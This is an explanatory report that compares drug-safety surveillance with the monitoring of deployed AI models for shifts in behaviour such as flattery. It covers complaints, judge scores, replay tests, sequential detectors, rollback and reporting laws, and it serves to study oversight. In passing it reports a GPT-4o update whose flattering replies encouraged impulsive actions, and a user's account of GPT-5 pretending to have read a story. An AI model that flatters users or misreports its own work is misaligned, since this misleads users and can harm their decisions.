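Health records can also weaken a suspicion that voluntary reports raised. In 2005, soon after the launch of Menactra, a vaccine against meningococcal disease, the CDC received a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome in recently vaccinated people. The syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is so rare that even a handful of cases looked worrying. But the cluster might have had another cause, such as a virus spreading at the time.

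The Datalink had monitored Menactra since its release without finding an increase in the syndrome. It found none over the next few weeks either, and vaccination went ahead nationally. Davis credits the system with giving federal agencies timely reassurance.

But the evidence was weak at first because the Datalink covered relatively few vaccinated people. Suppose its members would normally have had 0.2 cases on average in the period after vaccination. If the vaccine had increased the risk fivefold, the average would have been one case, but there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none. Davis acknowledges that a definitive answer required a much larger study. The early results were enough to argue against stopping the vaccination program, but not to show that the vaccine was safe.

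### How often do health records reveal new harms?

Most organizations still depend on voluntary reports to find new harms. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% of the signals, or about 70, rested on epidemiological data and analysis. In most of those cases, someone had first noticed the problem elsewhere and then used such data to investigate it.

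The 2.9% share is small partly because organizations have seldom searched health records for unknown harms, so it is a poor measure of what those records could reveal. Sentinel, the FDA's national system for analyzing health records, launched only in 2016 and originally focused on investigating signals found by other means.

Pilot projects are a better test, and their results have been modest. In one, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical alarms from a database of British primary care records. They closed more than 400 during validation and fully assessed only a few of the rest. The full assessments found no new adverse reactions, but they did provide useful information about delayed diagnoses and about prescriptions for patients who should not have received the drug.

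The FDA ran three broad searches in Sentinel, one each for semaglutide (a diabetes and weight-loss drug), erenumab (a migraine drug) and filgrastim (which raises white blood cell counts). The alarms were consistent with what was known about the drugs, and none led to a new signal. This suggests the method can detect real effects. There may have been nothing new to find, and three drugs are too few to tell how often such searches would succeed.

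A European project called EU-ADR compared the two sources and found a higher rate of false positives in electronic health records than in voluntary reports. A likely reason is that people file reports when they already suspect a drug, while health records include every illness that follows a prescription. For example, patients who take a heart drug will have more heart attacks than other people, whether or not the drug causes them.

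Laboratory-style evaluations often test whether a method can rediscover well-known reactions. Norén and colleagues caution that doctors record and report a reaction differently once it is well known, so a method that does well on old cases may do worse on new ones. Norén and colleagues recommend more pilots under realistic conditions.

The Datalink's successes came from testing a few vaccines for a few conditions that people already had some reason to suspect, while the British pilot searched much more broadly. On this evidence, health records are more useful for testing a specific suspicion than for finding harms that nobody has thought of. Voluntary reports are better suited to unexpected harms because a patient or doctor can describe anything, although somebody must first connect the illness with the product.

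The hospital study by Hao and colleagues appears to support automation more strongly. They examined the records of 500 cancer patients treated at one Chinese hospital between 2020 and 2024. Active monitoring, in which software flagged abnormal prescriptions, laboratory results and scans for doctors to check, found 160 drug reactions, while voluntary reports identified 50. Active monitoring also found reactions sooner, after an average of 4.2 days instead of 10.7.

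Most of the additional reactions were mild. Active monitoring found 95 mild reactions and voluntary reporting found 15, but for severe reactions the figures were 20 and 15. Automation had a much smaller advantage for severe reactions because people are more likely to report a reaction that puts a patient in the hospital than one that shows up only in a blood test.

The study looked back at records from a single hospital where staff underused voluntary reporting, and Hao and colleagues warn against concluding that active monitoring is inherently better. The exact ratios also deserve little weight because some of the figures are inconsistent. The study counts 52 severe reactions in total, but the two methods could have found at most 35 between them.

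The study also measured something different from the pilots. Detecting a patient's low white blood cell count after chemotherapy can help that patient, but doctors already know that chemotherapy can cause it. Software can be very good at finding such cases without discovering an unknown harm. Hao and colleagues did find two possible new links, one between certain immune therapies and darkening of the skin, and another between a class of targeted cancer drugs and heart problems, but they regard both as hypotheses to test in larger databases.

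Even at this hospital, about 25 of the 185 reactions the study counted, or one in seven, were found only through voluntary reports.

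## How could user reports and automated alarms be combined for AI models?

An AI company has some advantages over a drug regulator. It knows how many conversations each version of a model has had, it can replay old prompts on old versions, and it can often undo a change within hours. But it usually can't see what happens to users after they close the app, and users may enjoy a change that harms them.

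### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Drug regulators seldom know exactly how many people took a drug, and public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that these databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use a system and how often they report its failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count of incidents doesn't show whether a system is more harmful or just more popular.

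A company knows how much its model is used, and it can estimate the reporting rate by having a judge model score a random sample of replies. If 2% of ten million replies are flattering and 40 people complain about flattery, about one flattering reply in 5,000 leads to a complaint.

A company can replay the same prompts through two versions of a model, which is close to observing how the same patient fares both with and without a drug, something medicine can't do. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares a model with a compressed version of it on about 25,000 benchmark questions. The compressed version missed 1,816 questions that the original got right and got 1,378 right that the original missed, a net drop of 1.7 percentage points. Rerunning the original changed whether its answer was correct on only 331 questions, split almost evenly between gains and losses. The drop is 7.8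 standard errors because both versions answered the same questions. If each version had answered a separate set, it would be about 4, and reaching the same precision would take nearly four times as many questions.

To replay live traffic through an old version of a model, a company has to keep that version's system prompt, settings and serving software as well as its weights. It also has to store users' conversations, which its privacy rules may restrict. Replay works best one reply at a time. In a long conversation, users write each later message in response to the reply they actually got, so replay can't show where the conversation would have gone with the old version.

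The comparison with drug safety is weakest on outcomes, because a company's logs record the model's reply but rarely whether the user then quit a job or stopped taking medication. Health records can include both a vaccination and the seizure that followed it. OpenAI says that replies from its flattering GPT-4o update sometimes encouraged impulsive actions. A judge could have counted those replies, but counting the people who acted on them would have required information from outside the company.

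Evidence about a drug can also accumulate for decades because the drug stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in about a year, so each version lasted roughly ten weeks. Evidence that takes three months to collect would often be about a version that had already been replaced.

### When users approve, and when they complain anyway

User ratings can improve when a model's behavior gets worse. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users liked the update that made the model more flattering. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of ordinary replies and 0.5% of flattering ones. If flattering replies rise from 2% to 50% of the total, the overall thumbs-down rate falls from 0.99% to 0.75%, so a detector that flags only increases in that rate would miss the change.

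Users can also become more dissatisfied when a model has not changed. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, when voters chose one of the two models, they preferred the stronger one as often as before.

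The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's standards, although closer reading could have produced the same votes. The voters were also people interested in comparing models, not ordinary customers making complaints. The rise was gradual, so it can't explain an overnight surge. A better test would be a wave of complaints that careful measurement failed to confirm, but nobody seems to have documented one in detail.

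Chen and colleagues also found a way to reduce this problem. They subtracted the monthly changes in votes on other unchanged models, and the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could similarly keep an old version of its model in a small blind comparison with the new one. If ratings of both fall together, the raters or their questions have probably changed.

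Each channel for complaints has its own bias:

- Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrive immediately and in large numbers, but they seldom explain what was wrong and they favor agreeable replies.
- Feedback commands can send the company the session itself, and they helped Anthropic find the 2026 faults in Claude Code. People who know and use such a command are probably more technical than the average user.
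- Support tickets are tied to an account and often concern billing or limits. They can still point to a change in behavior. The bug that made Claude forgetful probably also used up customers' allowances too quickly, so complaints about both should have risen together.
- Public posts are visible to everyone, including reporters, and they exposed two of the changes to Grok within hours. But publicity encourages more posts, and many concern something other than the replies.

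A count of angry posts is hard to interpret because users complain about different kinds of problems. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes one Reddit user who reports that GPT-4o has disappeared from a phone app, another who is annoyed that OpenAI announced a voice feature and didn't deliver it, and a third who says that GPT-5 hallucinated twice in one session and pretended to have read a story. Only the third describes a fault that a judge could look for in stored replies. There is little research on which channel is fastest, and the known delays range from hours to weeks even for public complaints.

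### Proposals and legal duties

Several groups have proposed AI reporting systems modeled partly on those in medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting, with a government collecting reports from companies and other sources. It cites the US databases for drugs and vaccines as examples and notes that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage reporting. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from individual users to evaluate deployed systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers monitoring guidelines and a standard template as a starting point, because incident definitions and reporting practices differ across existing frameworks.

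The legal duties in force in 2026 are narrower. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay." act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines in the accompanying code of practice, which companies may choose to follow:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
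|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident, so an update that made a model more flattering could lead to a report if it seriously harmed someone, but a measured rise in flattery alone would not be enough. The company would have to include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, only after a serious incident had occurred. OpenAI released and fully withdrew its GPT-4o update in about five days, well within the 15-day limit.

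Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a general deadline of 15 days, or 10 if the incident may have caused a death. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many obligations for these systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is outside those sections, so it is unclear whether the delay affects the reporting duty.

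California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a sudden change of tone would not qualify as an incident on its own. The law's "critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and companies must report them within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the limit at 24 hours for an imminent threat. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets members of the public report incidents, as drug regulators do. But Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may not be able to see companies' reports, and puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

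The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats how California should sort the reports it receives as an open design question. For now, early detection of shifts in values or tone depends mainly on what companies choose to do.

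### From a pile of complaints to a tested score

A company could combine user reports and automated alarms in five steps. Drug safety agencies routinely use versions of the first two, but applying them to complaints about a chatbot is a proposal. Researchers or companies have tried parts of the other three on AI.

1. Sort complaints by topic and version. A language model can assign the topics, and the app can record which weights, system prompt, settings and group of servers produced the reply.
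2. Compare shares. Suppose 60 of 2,000 complaints about a new version mention flattery, compared with 40 of 8,000 about other versions. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, a ratio of 6.
3. Turn the topic into a score. Staff read the 60 complaints, write a rubric for a judge model, and check the judge's labels against their own. OpenAI added tests for flattery after the GPT-4o update, and the adaptive monitor that researchers ran on clinical notes wrote its own questions.
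4. Run the score on stored replies from before and after the release, and replay the same prompts on both versions if possible. Kaplan did the matched comparison with small open-weight models. Anthropic tested versions of its system prompt with individual lines removed while investigating complaints in 2026.
5. Monitor the score continuously with CUSUM or an e-detector, and add it to the tests for future releases. Anthropic runs production monitors, but companies have published little about how well any sequential detector works on live conversations.

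The second step can give an early warning. Under the Bayesian rule from drug safety, which requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 1, four flattery complaints among the first 133 complaints would be enough to trigger it. If complaints about the new version arrive at 2,000 a week, the first 133 would arrive in about 11 hours. Companies should count each user once, since one angry person could easily send four complaints.

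A company can also calculate complaints per conversation, whereas drug regulators usually can't calculate reports per patient. Suppose the new version has had one million conversations and the others eight million. The new version then has 60 flattery complaints per million conversations and the others have 5, a ratio of 12. This is twice the ratio of the shares because the new version received twice as many complaints per conversation overall.

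The two ratios are useful for different faults. Publicity about a release may bring more complaints of every kind, which would inflate the rate but barely change the shares. A serving bug that made all replies worse could have the same effect, so a company that looked only at shares might miss it. If the old and new versions share the faulty servers, complaints about both could rise and neither ratio would change much. The company would then have to compare groups of servers or look at complaints over time.

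The fourth step must use a random sample of ordinary replies. The conversations people complained about help in writing the rubric, but they would contain plenty of flattery even if the new version were no worse. Suppose the judge scores 1,140 random replies from each version, without being told which is which, and flags 23 from the old version and 46 from the new. If the versions were equally flattering, chance would produce a difference this large in about one comparison in 200.

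Users may still be right when the result is negative, because the problem may appear only late in long conversations or the rubric may not cover what bothered them. Before closing the investigation, the company could ask people to compare old and new replies without knowing which is which. This is a sensible check because, on Chatbot Arena, the preference for the stronger model stayed steady while absolute verdicts became harsher.

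### Averaging complaints and scores

Once a topic has a score, complaints and judge scores can contribute to a single alarm. The averaging rule for e-detectors allows this if both detectors update on the same schedule. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a chatbot.

Suppose both detectors update once an hour. In the complaint detector, each complaint that mentions flattery multiplies the wealth by 6, and every other complaint multiplies it by 0.97/0.995, or about 0.975. These multipliers average 1 while flattery complaints stay at 0.5% of all complaints, so the bet is fair. The judge detector uses the earlier bet on a rise from 2% to 4%. Each detector opens a new one-dollar bet every hour and keeps a running total of all its bets.

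The company averages the two totals and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1,000, which guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

If the complaint total reaches 1,800 and the judge total reaches 300, their average is 1,050 and the alarm sounds. To get the same guarantee from separate alarms, the company would have to set each threshold at 2,000, which neither total reaches.

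Complaints add little when the judge already recognizes the kind of flattery involved. At 1,000 scored replies an hour, the judge detector would catch a rise to 4% in about an hour. The complaint detector, with 12 complaints an hour, would need about 22 hours to bring the average to 1,000 by itself, but it would still work if the judge missed the new kind of flattery completely. If the company divided the complaint half of the weight equally among 100 topics, the complaint detector would take about 13 hours longer.

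Multiplying the two totals would be a mistake because both could have risen for the same reason. For example, a joke prompt that spreads online could increase both flattery complaints and flagged replies, and the product, 1,800 × 300 = 540,000, would then greatly overstate the evidence.

Averaging doesn't prevent false alarms caused by publicity either. The complaint bet is fair only if the expected share of flattery complaints stays at or below 0.5% while the model is unchanged, and a news story about flattering chatbots could easily push it higher. Giving the complaint detector a weight of 10% instead of 50% would delay the false alarm by only about five hours. An alarm that comes mostly from complaints should therefore trigger a replay test before a rollback.

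### From closer sampling to rollback

A company can match its response to the strength of the evidence and the likely harm. This table is a proposal, although companies have already used the stronger responses in it.

| Evidence | Response | Who could decide | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complaints or a rising score | Score more replies and replay prompts | Software, automatically | Mostly a proposal |
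| Replay confirms a shift | People read a sample, and the rollout pauses | Engineers and behavior specialists on duty | Partly, in companies' investigations |
| People judge the shift harmful | Edit the system prompt or restore the old version | A named manager, available at night and on weekends | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Severe harm with an unknown cause | Switch the feature off | The same manager, under rules agreed in advance | xAI, in July 2025 |

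A company can also combine a fast response with a slower one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it edited the system prompt to limit its model's flattery while it rolled back the update.

Waiting for near certainty is usually too cautious when a rollback is cheap. Let $R$ be the cost of a needless rollback, $L$ the cost of leaving a real shift in place for another day, and $p$ the probability that the shift is real and harmful. Rolling back now is better than waiting a day if

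$$p > \frac{R}{R+L}.$$

With $R$ at \$20,000 and $L$ at \$80,000, the threshold is 20%. If one release in 20 causes such a shift, evidence about five times as likely after a shift as without one is enough to reach that threshold. If $L$ were ten times greater, the threshold would fall to about 2.4%. US officials faced a similar choice in July 1999, when they postponed RotaShield vaccinations on inconclusive evidence, partly because a delay would do little harm.

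Rolling back may remove security fixes or bring back an older fault. When the harm is mild, the company can roll back a random half of users first. If flattery falls only in that half, the new version was the cause. If it falls in both, the cause was probably something else, such as a joke prompt that users stopped sending. Delaying the rollback for the other half would be hard to justify if the fault were dangerous.

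OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised more careful releases, but they still judge their own products, and they may lose users or money if they roll back an update. After launching, despite testers' concerns, an update that flattered users, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Anthropic promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make its models less capable.

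Drug regulators can overrule a manufacturer, and some governments are gaining similar powers over AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California doesn't yet have a comparable power. If they became law, the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown power is unlikely to settle whether a chatbot has become too flattering.
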